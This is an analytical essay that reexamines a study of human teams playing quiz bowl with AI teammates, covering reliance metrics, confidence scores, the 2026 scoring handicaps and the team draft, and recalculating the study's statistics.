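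Gor and colleagues count about 150 muting decisions, but 24 games with four AIs each allow at most 96 mutes that last for the rest of the game, so their count must include something else. They also report that early mutings came 9.8 questions too soon on average, and that all mutings averaged 3.4 questions too soon. These averages are inconsistent, because if 18% of mutings were 9.8 questions early and the rest were on time or late, the overall average could be at most 1.8 questions early. The dataset is public, so readers can recalculate the average.

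Even if the percentages are right, late muting is weak evidence of over-reliance. A real team can only learn how an AI buzzes by letting it buzz, while the imaginary team with hindsight knows from the start that the AI will do badly.

A Bayesian example shows how long this can reasonably take. Suppose two teams both expect a new AI to be right on 70% of its buzzes, but one is much surer of this than the other. A Beta distribution can represent such beliefs. Its two numbers act like counts of right and wrong buzzes that the team has already seen. The unsure team starts from Beta(1.4, 0.6), as if it had seen only two buzzes, and the confident team from Beta(7, 3), as if it had seen ten. After each new buzz, a team adds 1 to the matching count, and its estimate is the number right divided by the total. If every buzz is wrong, the estimates fall as follows:

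| Wrong buzzes so far | Unsure team | Confident team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.636 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.583 |
| 3 | 0.280 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.233 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| 6 | 0.175 | 0.438 |

With a threshold of 0.444, the unsure team should mute the AI after two wrong buzzes and the confident team after six. If the AI buzzes on every other tossup, the unsure team would mute it after four tossups and the confident team after twelve. In hindsight, the best time to mute it was before the first tossup, so Gor and colleagues' method would count both teams as late, although both acted sensibly on what they knew.

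Early muting can be sensible too. An AI that is right 70% of the time has a 9% chance of getting its first two buzzes wrong. The unsure team would then mute it, even though it might have been right for the rest of the game.

The example considers only the next buzz. Because a mute was permanent in 2025, a team that looked further ahead had reason to wait longer before muting the AI. After six wrong buzzes, the confident team expects to lose only 0.3 points by allowing a seventh. If the seventh is right, the team's estimate rises to 0.47, and further buzzes are worth 1.2 points each. That possibility makes the seventh worth allowing if the team expects at least one more buzz after it.

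Strong players have reason to mute the AI sooner. If waiting is worth 5 points to them, their threshold is 0.56, and they should mute after one wrong buzz if they are unsure of the AI, or after three if they are confident in it. How late a team mutes therefore depends on its prior expectations and its own players' skill, as well as its trust in the AI.

*2025 human teams* (2025), the notice inviting the 2025 players, told them that the questions were designed to stump computers and warned them not to pick AIs that buzz in with wrong answers. The players also learned from earlier rounds. The order in which teams preferred AIs in the draft roughly matched how accurately the AIs buzzed, with a rank correlation of 0.79 in person and 0.67 online, where 1 would be a perfect match. These figures are imprecise because each event had only eight AIs. If players muted AIs late mostly because they were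 still learning, late muting should have become less common in later rounds. Researchers could check this in the released data.

The interface may also have affected when teams muted an AI. Gor and colleagues suspect that requiring an explicit step to mute an AI made muting more common. The extra step could as easily have delayed muting, because a team busy with the game had to remember to take it.

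To find real over-reliance, an organiser would need to know what each team believed before the game. The organiser could ask the players how many of an AI's next ten buzzes they expect to be right, and how many wrong buzzes in a row would make them mute it. A team that kept the AI on well past that limit would be over-relying by its own standard. The organiser could also apply simple rules to the same log, such as muting every AI from the start or after its second wrong buzz. If one of these rules also captured 79% of the possible gain, the teams' success with the mute would not show that they judged particular AIs well.

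## Showing the AI's answer after a human answer: bonus rounds in quiz bowl

On tossups, players had to decide whether to trust an AI before they knew its answer. On each part of a bonus in 2025, they first agreed on their own answer, then saw both AIs' answers with their confidence and explanations. They discussed the question again before giving their final answer, which was the one scored. The organisers did not tell them whether their first answer was right before they gave the final one.

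QANTA (2025) told the AI builders that the team captain would make the final decision. There was no penalty for a wrong final answer, so a team with no answer of its own had every reason to submit an AI's answer, even a doubtful one.

### What the first answer makes measurable

If the organisers had recorded only the AIs' answers to the question about boron and fluorine, carbon and nitrogen, and the team's final answer, nitrogen, they couldn't have told whether the players knew the answer or copied it. But they had also recorded nitrogen as the team's first answer, so they could tell that the players knew it and resisted a wrong suggestion.

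However, asking players for their own answer first may change what they do next. Players who have just agreed on an answer may be reluctant to drop it, which would increase under-reliance, but they may also be better prepared to spot a bad suggestion. Gor and colleagues cite research in which people over-relied on AI less often when they had to engage with its explanations before deciding, and answering first could have a similar effect. The 2025 results may therefore not apply to someone who asks a chatbot and sees its answer straight away. An organiser could check by skipping the initial human answer on randomly chosen bonus parts and comparing the final scores.

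### The formulas for over-reliance and under-reliance

Gor and colleagues define both errors as conditional probabilities:

under-reliance = P(s = 0 | h = 0, a_r > 0)

over-reliance = P(s = 1 | h = 1, a_g < 1)

The vertical bar means "given that". The value of h is 1 if the team's first answer was right and 0 if it was wrong or missing, and s is 1 if the team changed its answer. The value a_g is the proportion of the two AIs that answered correctly, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The value a_r is the same proportion, except that an AI also counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in its explanation.

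Under-reliance is therefore the rate at which the team kept its answer when the team was wrong and at least one AI's output contained the right answer. Over-reliance is the rate at which the team changed its answer when the team was right and at least one AI was wrong.

In the boron and fluorine question, one AI was right, so a_g is 0.5. The first row below is what happened, and the others are variations on it:

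| First answer | Final answer | h | s | How the formulas treat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | Nitrogen | 1 | 0 | A chance to over-rely, which the team avoided |
| Nitrogen | Carbon | 1 | 1 | Over-reliance |
| Carbon | Carbon | 0 | 0 | Under-reliance |
| None | Nitrogen | 0 | 1 | A chance to under-rely, which the team avoided |
| None | Carbon | 0 | 1 | The same as the row above |

The formulas do not cover the last row, where the team followed the wrong AI when the other one had the right answer. This is neither over-reliance, because the team had no correct answer to give up, nor under-reliance, because the team changed its answer. A designer should count such cases separately as choosing the wrong AI.

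The formulas also miss some of the harm an AI can do during a discussion. QANTA gives the example of a question about how close capital cities are to each other, whose answer was Luxembourg City. The AIs suggested Bonn and Brussels, and teams that had discussed Luxembourg were drawn towards those suggestions. If a team had recorded Luxembourg as its first answer and then switched, the formula counts the switch as over-reliance. If one player had proposed Luxembourg but the team had not agreed on it, h is 0 and no AI was right, so neither formula counts the case.

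The question about Bruegel's *Peasant Wedding* falls outside them too, unless one of the AIs mentioned bowls in its explanation. The AIs' suggestions may still have stopped the players from considering answers other than pies. An organiser could detect this kind of harm by asking each player to write down an answer before the team discusses the question.

### How often teams made each error

Gor and colleagues report under-reliance of 3.9% and over-reliance of 1.7% (3.7% and 1.5% in the conference version). They conclude that the teams were sometimes too cautious about taking advice.

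These percentages are probably too low, because both seem to include cases that the formulas exclude. The 3.9% is 39 errors out of 998 cases. But the team was wrong and an AI right on only about 38% of questions (81.2% minus 42.8%), or roughly 550 of the 1,440 reported answers. In most of the other 450 or so cases, presumably neither AI had a right answer for the team to adopt.

The 1.7% is 11 errors out of 666 cases. In 421 of the 666, the two AIs agreed with each other, and in nearly all of those they must also have agreed with the team's correct answer, so the team had no wrong AI answer to follow.

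A chart in the conference version gives numbers that fit the definitions better. Its percentages are printed 100 times too large, but the error counts can be worked out from them:

| | Errors | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance, main figure | 39 | 998 | 3.9% |
| Under-reliance, conference chart | 36 | 514 | 7.0% |
| Over-reliance, main figure | 11 | 666 | 1.7% |
| Over-reliance, conference chart | 9 | 641 | 1.4% |
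| Over-reliance, conference chart, without cases where the team and both AIs agreed on the right answer | 9 | 243 | 3.7% |

The chart's 514 and 641 cases add up to 1,155, or 80.2% of 1,440. That nearly matches the conference version's figure of 80.5% for questions on which somebody was right at first. The best estimates are therefore about 7% for under-reliance and 4% for over-reliance. Under-reliance is still higher, but with so few errors the difference could be due to chance.

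The total number of answers is unclear. The main figures add up to 998 + 666 = 1,664 answers, not 1,440. Since 24 games × 20 bonuses × 3 parts is 1,440, that figure may be the number of questions scheduled rather than the number answered. The analysis of explanations covers 3,720 explanations, which at two per answer would mean 1,860 answers. Neither version of the paper explains these differences, so it would be safer to recalculate the rates from the released data before using them.

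Gor and colleagues report that teams were right in 5.5% of cases where nobody was right at first. The error counts suggest that this is probably a share of all answers, rather than only of those where nobody was right at first. In the conference version, somebody was right at first on 80.5% of questions. Teams got about 45 of these wrong, or 3.1% of all questions, but their final score was still 0.9 points higher, at 81.4%. They must therefore have found new correct answers on at least 4% of all questions. Marking errors could matter most if the 5.5% is a share of all answers.

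### Confident teams and unsure teams

The overall under-reliance rate combines teams that were confident in a wrong answer with teams that were unsure or had no answer, and the rates for these two groups were very different. One author watched the recordings and judged how confident each team was in its first answer. Teams that were wrong and unsure, or had no answer, failed to follow correct advice in 9 of 820 cases (1.1%). Teams that were wrong but confident failed to follow it in 30 of 178 cases (16.9%).

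The 820 cases are weak evidence of how well teams judge an AI's answer, because a team with no answer loses nothing by submitting the AI's. It would do so even if it thought the AI had a 5% chance of being right. Teams with no answer, or with little confidence in their own, adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time.

The confident cases are a better test because the players already had an answer they believed in and would have to give it up to accept a different one from an AI. A designer studying under-reliance should collect enough of these cases to report them separately. It would also be better to ask the players how confident they are before they see the AIs' answers, since an observer may mistake a loud player for a confident team.

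### When one AI agrees with the team

Teams in the study had their highest error rate when their own answer was wrong, one AI gave the same wrong answer and the other AI was right. They kept the wrong answer in 20 of 31 such cases (64.5%). These 20 cases account for about half of all under-reliance errors. Gor and colleagues attribute them to confirmation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to evidence that supports what one already believes.

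With 31 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 79%, and it would be wider if it accounted for repeated teams and questions. The conference version gives 60.7% in one place and 57.6% in another, while its chart shows 72% of 25 cases. All of these figures are far above the overall rate, so the pattern is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

It is much less clear that bias was the cause. Players know only that one AI agrees with them and the other does not, so they can't tell that their answer is wrong. In the conference chart, among questions that somebody got right, exactly one AI agreed with the team in 184 cases where the team was right and 25 where it was wrong. A team that always kept its answer in this situation would have been right in 184 of 209 cases (88%), but its under-reliance rate would have been 100%.

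The real teams wrongly gave up three of their 184 right answers and changed seven of their 25 wrong ones. If all seven changes were to the right answer, they got 188 of the 209 right, four more than if they had always kept their answer. Teams might have done even better by reading the explanations more carefully, but a high error rate on the 25 questions they first got wrong does not show that they gave too much weight to the AI's agreement.

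An organiser could test for bias by showing the same three answers to players who had not yet answered, without revealing which one came from a team. If those players chose the right answer more often than the original team did, a likely explanation would be that the team was defending its own answer.

### When the two AIs agree with each other

Teams almost never rejected a correct answer that both AIs gave. They under-relied in 3 of 417 cases when the AIs agreed, compared with 36 of 581 when the AIs disagreed. Trusting shared answers is sensible, but agreement is weaker evidence when two AIs run on the same or similar models, as several of the 2025 agents did, because they may make the same mistakes.

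Gor and colleagues report conflicting results for cases in which both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. They write in the text that over-reliance rose above 10% as teams gave up correct answers, but their table and the conference chart show no over-reliance when the AIs agreed. The chart contains only seven cases in which the team was correct and both AIs agreed on a different answer.

The text may be describing all cases in which neither AI supported the team, whether or not the AIs agreed with each other. In the conference chart, teams gave up a right answer in 6 of 59 such cases (10.2%), and the AIs disagreed with each other in all six. This would explain the sentence, but the authors have not confirmed it. Seven cases are still too few to show whether experienced players can resist two AIs that are wrong in the same way. An organiser could test this by including more questions that are likely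 to produce a shared mistake.

### Confidence scores

The author who watched the recordings also noted why teams chose the answers they did. The analysis covers 682 cases in which a team revised its answer, had a real choice to make and had at least one right answer to choose from. In 375 of them, the two AIs agreed and the team took their answer. These are the reasons in the other 307, with the case counts worked out from the published percentages:

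| Main reason for the choice | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The players' own knowledge | 231 | 90.9% |
| An AI's explanation | 30 | 83.3% |
| No clear reason | 22 | 50.0% |
| An AI's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| An AI's confidence score | 11 | 54.5% |

Gor and colleagues describe choosing by confidence as barely better than chance, and give its accuracy as 52.3% in the text. But 54.5% of 11 cases is six right and five wrong, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Players may also have used the confidence scores only when they knew nothing about the topic and found both explanations unconvincing. A fairer test would take every question on which exactly one AI was right and check how often that AI was the more confident of the two, whether or not any player used the scores.

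Teams that took the answer on which both AIs agreed were right 100% of the time, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers selected only cases in which the team or an AI was right. If the team's own answer was wrong, the answer the AIs shared had to be right. A team could fail only by giving up a right answer for a wrong one that both AIs shared, and teams hardly ever had the opportunity to do that.

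Comparisons between AIs' confidence scores are still doubtful because the agents' builders used different methods to produce the scores. One agent reported zero confidence unless all the models it consulted gave the same answer, while another adjusted its score according to how complete the question was. A score of 87% from one agent might therefore be a better sign of a correct answer than 93% from another, as it was on the boron and fluorine question. Gor and colleagues recommend putting all the scores on a common scale. An organiser could do this by running each agent on the same practice questions and replacing its stated confidence with its accuracy on the practice questions where it reported that level of confidence.

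The 2026 leaderboard may instead encourage overconfidence. TRAILS measures an AI's calibration as the average gap between its stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An AI that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an average gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it always reported 100%, its average gap would fall to 0.30, which looks better even though the AI now overstates its confidence. Squaring each gap before averaging removes this incentive, because the AI would then score 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

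### Whether teams learned which AI to follow

Gor and colleagues report that when the AIs disagreed, teams chose the right one more often as the rounds went on, rising from 27.1% of the time to 75.0%, or to 87.5% in the conference version. They argue that this rules out blind deference, since a team that picked between two AIs at random would stay near 50%.

Over the whole tournament, teams that did not know the answer picked the right AI 83.3% of the time. This is higher than both 27.1% and 75.0%, so the rise from 27.1% to 75.0% probably applies only to the hardest questions, where Gor and colleagues found the most improvement. Each round may have had very few of these questions. The starting figure is also well below 50%, so teams that kept their own wrong answer may have been counted as failures, along with those that chose the wrong AI.

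Players tried to learn. One advised a teammate to "trust System 1, not System 7, bro". But other things also changed between rounds. Each game had questions on a single theme, such as music or spatial reasoning, so a later round may have had a theme that made good answers easier to tell from bad ones. The tournaments also ended with knockout playoffs, which removed the weaker teams. An organiser could separate learning from these effects by giving different teams the themes in different orders and comparing only teams that played every round.

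### What makes an explanation convincing

To find out which explanations deserved trust and which ones received it, Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation. Software calculated 49 of them, such as length and the number of words shared with the question. GPT-4o rated the other eight on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then tested how well each feature, by itself, predicted whether the AI was right and which of two explanations the players followed:

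| Best predictors that the AI was right | Accuracy | Best predictors that players followed it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the question | 76% | Contains quotation marks | 70% |
| Cites clues as evidence | 74% | Comments on its own thinking ("I believe") | 70% |
| Shows knowledge of the subject | 74% | Is similar in meaning to the question | 66% |
| Wording matches the stated confidence | 74% | Shares many words with the question | 63% |

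Gor and colleagues conclude that people responded to surface features when they should have looked at the quality of the reasoning. Citing clues from the question was the only feature among the top ten on both sides. In one online game, Magicarp gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, while a second AI gave a different answer with 80%. A player said "I trust [System 1's] citation more", because the second AI had quoted the question. The team switched to its answer, which was right.

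The evidence on what players trusted is thin. It comes from only 90 choices, so a figure of 70% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Citing clues predicted the players' choices with 58% accuracy, which could be chance. With 57 features, about three would pass the usual test for statistical significance even if none had any effect.

The evidence on correctness has a different problem. GPT-4o may have known the answers to many of the questions, and an explanation that leads to the right answer is likely to seem to show an understanding of the question. Its ratings may therefore partly reflect its own view of the answer, a second opinion that the players did not have. The accuracies should also be compared with a baseline of about 59%, since the AIs were right about that often and predicting that every answer was right would get the same score.

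Players may have had good reason to like quotation marks, because an explanation that quotes the question is easier to check. But quoting is not a reliable sign of a correct answer, and builders could easily exploit the preference. The 2026 leaderboard measures how often another AI model adopts an agent's answer after seeing the agent's confidence and explanation. An agent could raise that figure by becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate, so organisers should penalise an agent when the other model adopts its wrong answers.

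Gor and colleagues also report that explanations citing specific clues made teams 12% more likely to abandon wrong answers. Clues may be easier to cite when the question is easy or the AI's answer is right, so the citation may not have caused the change. An organiser could test this by showing some teams an AI answer with the cited clue and other teams the same answer without it.

### Whether strong players use AI well

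Gor and colleagues found that a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. Teams in the middle had the best balance between the two kinds of error, while one strong team rejected too much good advice and one weak team accepted too much bad advice. If this holds more widely, an employer choosing people to work with an AI would need to test them with the AI rather than rely on how well they do the job alone. A mixed tournament would also rank teams partly on their skill at using AI, which an ordinary quiz does not measure.

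Nine teams are too few to show much about how the two skills are related, because a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant. A result near zero is therefore compatible with a fairly strong positive or negative link. An organiser would need about 29 teams for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3.

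The error rates of individual teams are also very imprecise, because the 11 cases of over-reliance average just over one per team. If a weak team starts with 20 right answers and gives up two of them, its over-reliance rate is 10%, and one different decision would halve it. The paper is also inconsistent about how skill affects the way teams use AI answers. In the introduction to the conference version, Gor and colleagues write that skilled teams were especially likely to stick with a wrong answer when an AI agreed with it, but in an appendix they write that skilled players judged the AIs better than less skilled ones did.

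The draft makes teams even harder to compare. It tended to give weaker teams the better AIs, and a team that accepts nearly every AI answer seems to have better judgement when its AI is good. To compare how well people use AI, an organiser could hold a separate round in which every team gets the same questions and the same AI answers, including enough wrong ones to catch a team that accepts them all.

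## Charging for help: handicaps and what they reveal

In 2025 the AIs' answers were free, and every team saw them on every part of a bonus. For 2026, QANTA put a price on them. The players get two seconds to write down individual answers. They then agree on one answer and tell the moderator whether they want to see what the AIs said. If they decline, their answer stands. If they look, they have five seconds to discuss before the captain must answer or abstain. Each part is worth:

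| Decision | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without looking | 10 | 0 |
| Look, then answer | 5 | 0 |
| Look, then abstain | 1 (nobody had the right answer) | 0 (somebody had it) |

Looking at the AIs' answers halves the points for a correct response, even if those answers only confirm what the players had already said. A team that looks at them for all three parts of the bonus can earn at most 15 points instead of 30.

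### When looking pays

Let h now stand for the team's chance of being right unaided, and t for its chance after looking. Refusing help earns 10h points on average. Looking earns 5t plus a small amount, a, for the option to abstain. A team should therefore look when

5t + a > 10h

If we ignore a, this means looking only when h is less than half of t, that is, when the AIs would more than double the team's chance of being right. The loss from looking depends entirely on what the players already know, ranging from nothing if they have no idea to 5 points if they are certain.

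The 2025 teams were right on about 82% of parts after seeing the AIs' answers. With t = 0.82, a team should look when h is below 0.41. The option to abstain adds at most 0.18 points, because abstaining earns 1 point and can only help on the 18% of parts the team would otherwise get wrong. This raises the cut-off to at most 0.43. Better AIs wouldn't raise it much further, since a team that was 51% sure of its own answer should not look even if the AIs were always right.

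Once a team has looked, it has lost the 5 points and must choose between answering and abstaining. If there is only one candidate answer, with a chance p of being right, answering earns 5p points on average and abstaining earns 1 − p, so abstaining is better only when p is below one in six. If there are two candidates, each with chance p, abstaining earns 1 − 2p and the cut-off drops to one in seven. If players are certain that every candidate is wrong, abstaining earns them 1 point, so a new guess is better only if they give it more than a one in five chance of being right.

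The rules do not define "nobody". The organisers do not collect the players' written answers, so a team could presumably earn the point for abstaining even if one player had written the right answer and been talked out of it.

The 2025 results give some idea of how these incentives would work. In the breakdown by Gor and colleagues, teams that seemed confident in their first answer were right in 632 of 810 cases (78%). Teams that seemed unsure, or had no answer, were right in only 34 of 854 (4%), although about 73% of the AI answers in such cases were correct. Here is roughly what four policies would have earned under the 2026 scoring, leaving out points for abstaining:

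| Policy | Points per part | Parts right |
|---|---|---|
| Never look | 4.3 | 43% |
| Always look | 4.1 | 82% |
| Look when unsure | 5.7 | 76% |
| Look only when the first answer is wrong | 6.3 | 83% |

The third row is the least certain, because it relies on an observer's judgement of confidence and on a breakdown that covers more answers than the other figures do. Players would probably also try harder on a first answer that could earn them 10 points.

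Still, the first two rows are almost equal, so a team gains very little from a general liking or dislike of AI. Nearly all the gain comes from knowing which of its own answers are right. The 2026 bonus therefore tests how well players know when they are right at least as much as how well they judge the AIs.

### What the price reveals

The 2026 game records whether players choose to consult the AIs, a decision nobody had to make in 2025. That choice makes the game more like ordinary life, where people first have to decide whether asking a chatbot is worth the trouble.

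If a team plays for points, looking implies that it believes h is below about half of t, and refusing implies the opposite. But refusing doesn't show whether the team is sure of itself or thinks little of its AIs. The organiser could separate the two by asking the players, before they choose, how likely their own answer is to be right. If they say 30% and still refuse to look, they must put their chance with the AIs below about 60%, or have some other reason for refusing.

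Teams also have reasons to look or not look that don't depend on their opinion of the AIs. A team that is 25 points behind on the last bonus can win only by getting all three parts right without looking. Early in a tournament, a team may look more often than the formula recommends because it wants to learn what its AIs know. At h = 0.5 and t = 0.82, looking lowers a team's score by only 0.9 points on average, which could be worthwhile if it helps the team choose better later. An organiser who wants to infer beliefs from looks should analyse the first round and the closing questions of each game separately from the rest.

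Deducting points for help also improves the human baseline, because players now earn full points for their first answer if they keep it. They still have little reason to work at that answer when they already plan to look at the help.

### What the price hides

Suppose that h = 0.6 and t = 0.9. Refusing help earns 6 points on average and looking earns 4.5, so the team should refuse to maximize its score, even though this lowers its chance of being right by 30 percentage points. Score and accuracy conflict in this way whenever h is between half of t and t. If t = 0.82, they conflict whenever the team is between 41% and 82% sure of its answer.

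An organiser can't treat such a refusal as under-reliance, at least not in the sense of a mistake by the players. Appropriate reliance, as defined earlier, depends on which choice is better, and here the better choice for points differs from the better choice for accuracy.

Measures of complementarity run into the same difficulty. In 2025, at least one of a team's two AIs was right on 77.6% of parts, and the real teams beat that baseline. In the table above, teams that look when unsure get 76% of parts right, which is below it. If the 2026 teams also fell below it, the reason might be that they were playing well under the new rules.

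The rules do not set a score for an AI that answers alone. A randomly picked 2025 AI was right 59.4% of the time. At 10 points for each right answer, it would average 5.9 points a part, slightly more than the 5.7 of the team that looks when unsure. At 5 points, which a team would get for copying the AI's answer, it would average only 3.0. The organiser has to choose one of these values before anybody can say whether the team outscored its AI.

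Confident teams that refuse to look at the AIs' answers also leave no record of how they would have treated them. Confident teams made most of the reliance errors in 2025, including 8 of the 11 cases of over-reliance and 30 of the 39 cases of under-reliance. If the 2026 teams refuse help whenever they are confident, about three quarters of such errors will be missing from the data.

Some of the errors really will disappear. A team that has settled on Luxembourg City and doesn't look at the AI's answer can't be swayed by its suggestion of Brussels. But an employer couldn't use that team's low rate of over-reliance to predict how it would behave in an office where the AI's suggestion appears on the screen unasked.

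An organiser also cannot measure the value of help by comparing the parts where teams looked with the parts where they did not. In the 2025 figures, the AIs raised accuracy from 4% to 73% on the parts where teams looked. But teams would be right on 78% of the parts where they did not look, so the comparison would make the AIs seem harmful.

Two changes would recover much of the missing information. The organiser could log the AIs' answers even when the team refuses to see them, which would show how often a right answer was available. The organiser could also show the AIs' answers anyway on one in ten refusals, chosen at random, and award the full 10 points for a right final answer. Players who know this have a little more reason to refuse, so the cut-off at t = 0.82 falls from 0.41 to 0.36, but the organiser would see what confident teams do with advice.

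### The draft as a handicap

The draft, which gives weaker teams first choice, also works as a handicap, though it changes which AIs a team gets and leaves the points alone. How much it helps the weaker teams depends on a detail of the order. At the in-person event in 2025, teams picked one AI at a time, from the weakest team to the strongest and then back again. Under the 2026 rules the captain of the team with the worst record picks two AIs at once, followed by the next-worst team. Suppose there are four teams and eight AIs, whose accuracies are evenly spread from 80% down to 30% (the range in 2025), and that everybody ranks the AIs correctly:

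| Team | 2025 picks | Average accuracy | 2026 picks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 1st and 8th | 55% | 1st and 2nd | 76% |
| Third | 2nd and 7th | 55% | 3rd and 4th | 62% |
| Second | 3rd and 6th | 55% | 5th and 6th | 48% |
| Strongest | 4th and 5th | 55% | 7th and 8th | 34% |

The 2025 order gave every team equally good AIs on average. The weakest team still had some advantage, because it got the best single AI and could mute the worst one on tossups. The 2026 order is a much heavier handicap, and it could easily go too far by leaving the best players with AIs that are hardly worth consulting.

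The effect also depends on the pool of AIs. On QANTA's 2026 leaderboard, five systems got between 88.7% and 89.8% of bonus parts right, and the next best got 53.6%. In a pool like that, picking first would be almost no better than picking fifth, but a team that picked sixth would be much worse off.

### What the draft order revealed

A draft also produces data on which AIs the players thought were best. Gor and colleagues converted the 2025 picks into Elo ratings, the kind of rating used for chess players, and compared the resulting order with how well the AIs performed. These are the rank correlations for four measures of performance:

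| Event | Points on tossups | Points on bonuses | All points | Accuracy when buzzing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Online | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

These correlations are fairly high, given that players started with only nicknames to go on. Gor and colleagues suggest that the in-person correlations were mostly higher because the players there talked more about the AIs. The difference between the events could also be chance, because with eight AIs at each event, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.9. If talk was the reason, the picks partly reflect what players heard from each other, so several teams choosing the same AI early would be weaker evidence than it seems.

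At both events the players were better at ranking the AIs on tossup points than on bonus points. This could again be chance, but a plausible explanation is that everybody in the room hears an AI buzz and learns whether it was right, while only the team that wins a tossup sees its AIs' answers to the bonus. Teams will see even fewer bonus answers in 2026, when they will be charged for them, so their picks may become a poorer guide to the AIs' knowledge.

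Players who are weak on science may sensibly choose an AI that is good at science over one that is more accurate in general, so an early pick does not always show which AI they think is best overall. Picks made before the first game are uninformed, so an organiser should leave them out of any measure of what the players learned.

### Separating the players from their AIs

A draft based on the standings makes it hard to compare teams by their uplift. If a strong team goes from 60% to 80% with its AIs and a weak team goes from 30% to 80%, the weak team's uplift is 50 points and the strong team's is 20. This doesn't show that the weak team is better at using AI, because it had more room to improve and may have had better AIs.

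With four teams, an organiser could avoid this by dividing eight AIs into four fixed pairs and rotating the pairs, so that every team plays with every pair over four rounds. No two teams would share an AI in any round. The tournament would be less even, and there would be no picks to analyse. To still learn which AIs the teams prefer, the organiser could have each team rank all eight before every round and, in one round chosen at random afterwards, assign the AIs by those rankings instead of by rotation. Teams would then have a reason to rank honestly, and a full ranking contains more information than two picks.

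### Charging AI systems for their size

The builders of the AIs face a handicap of a different kind. QANTA divides the systems into size classes, including one for systems under 500 MB and one for those under 6 GB, and reduces their scores by the formula

V′ = V × (1 − S/C)

where V is the raw score, S the size of the system and C the maximum size in its class. In the 500 MB class, a 400 MB system with a raw score of 0.80 ends up with 0.16. A 100 MB system with half the raw score ends up with 0.32 and beats it. A system exactly at the limit scores zero however good its answers are.

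The organisers also add 100 MB to the size of every submission in the format of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. This takes 20% off a system's raw score in the smallest class and less than 2% in the 6 GB class. The heavyweight class has no stated size limit beyond what the submission system can support, so builders in that class can't work out the deduction from the rules alone.

Size deflation rewards efficient engineering. It depends on an AI's size, not on whether anybody asks for its help, and it does not change the human teams' scores. A captain should therefore ignore it and draft the most useful AI available, so an AI that no team wants could win its size class.

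QANTA planned separate recognition, without prize money, for the system that human teams chose most often and the one that most raised human accuracy. The draft complicates both awards. If every AI gets drafted in every round, all of them are chosen equally often, and only the order of the picks shows which ones teams preferred. The AI that most raises accuracy may be one that weak teams kept picking first, because their scores had the most room to rise.

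### The missing results of June 2026

Nobody appears to have published data on how the human teams played on 27 and 28 June 2026, including how often they looked, how often they abstained and which modes they chose for their AIs on tossups. The organisers may have presented some of these figures at EMM-QA (2026), the Seoul workshop that hosted the computer competition, which scheduled a 20-minute overview of the results for 11 July.

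The published figures measure the AI systems, not how often people choose to look at their advice. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents* reports that "human participants" accepted its system's recommendations 33.8% of the time. But according to the manual on QANTA's leaderboard, the player who accepts or rejects the advice is a language model, GPT-4o-mini. The leaderboard's "effect" score also measures how much a system's answers raise GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. The system with the largest effect raised it by 17.1 points, while the system with the most accurate answers raised it by 15.8. Neither the acceptance rate nor the effect score includes a penalty for looking, so they can't predict what people would do when getting help halves the points.

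### Varying the price

With a single handicap, the organiser learns only whether h was above or below one fraction of t. Using several would show how the team's use of help changes with the handicap. Let k be the number of points for a right answer after looking, which is 5 under the 2026 rules. Leaving abstentions aside, a team should look when h/t is below k/10. If it looks on 50% of parts when k is 5 and on 62% when k is 7, then on about 12% of parts it believes its unaided chance is between 50% and 70% of its chance with the AIs.

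The 2025 figures suggest which values of k to use. If teams were right roughly 90% of the time after seeing the AIs' answers, h/t was about 0.05 for unsure teams and 0.86 for confident ones. If every case were like one of these averages, teams would look at the AIs' answers on about half of all parts at any k from 1 to 8, and on every part at 9. Real confidence varies more than that, but moving k from 5 to 6 might still change very little, so an organiser should include some values close to 10.

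The moderator should draw the price at random for each part and announce it only after the players have given their first answer, since they might not bother to think if they knew the price was low. Different teams could face different prices on the same question. With four prices, a tournament with as many answers as the one in 2025 would have 360 answers at each price, enough to estimate a look rate of about 50% to within 5 percentage points. A single team would have only about 40 answers at each price, which would widen the margin to about 15 percentage points.

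One of the point deductions for help should be zero, with k at 10 and looking still optional. Players who turn down help that loses them no points can't be protecting their score, so the organiser could ask them why they declined.

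## Choosing the questions and generalising beyond them

A team will struggle to beat its best member unless its people and AI get different questions wrong, whatever the team must give up to use the AI's help. The game's designer can therefore create or remove complementarity by choosing the questions.

For the 2025 bonuses, the Maryland organisers tried to create complementarity with questions that neither side could easily answer alone. Gor and colleagues then sorted the questions by how often each side got them right. They called a question harder for humans if the AIs were more than 20 percentage points ahead, harder for AI if the humans were that far ahead, and hard for both if each side scored below 40%. In this table the shares are real and the accuracies are invented:

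| Type of question | Share in 2025 | People right | AI right | Only the people right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder for humans | 45% | 30% | 80% | 6% |
| Balanced | 26% | 70% | 70% | 21% |
| Hard for both | 18% | 15% | 15% | 13% |
| Harder for AI | 11% | 75% | 30% | 53% |

Weighted by the 2025 shares, these accuracies average 43% for people and 60% for the AI, close to the actual 42.8% and 59.4%. The last column assumes that, within each type, people are no more likely to be right when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

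Changing only the mix gives these results. The final column is for a team that picks the right answer 90% of the time when exactly one side has it:

| Mix, in the order above | People alone | AI alone | Oracle selection | Available gain | Team's complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 26 / 18 / 11 (as in 2025) | 42.7% | 60.2% | 76.4% | 16.2 | +11.2 |
| 56 / 26 / 18 / 0 | 37.7% | 65.7% | 76.8% | 11.1 | +6.1 |
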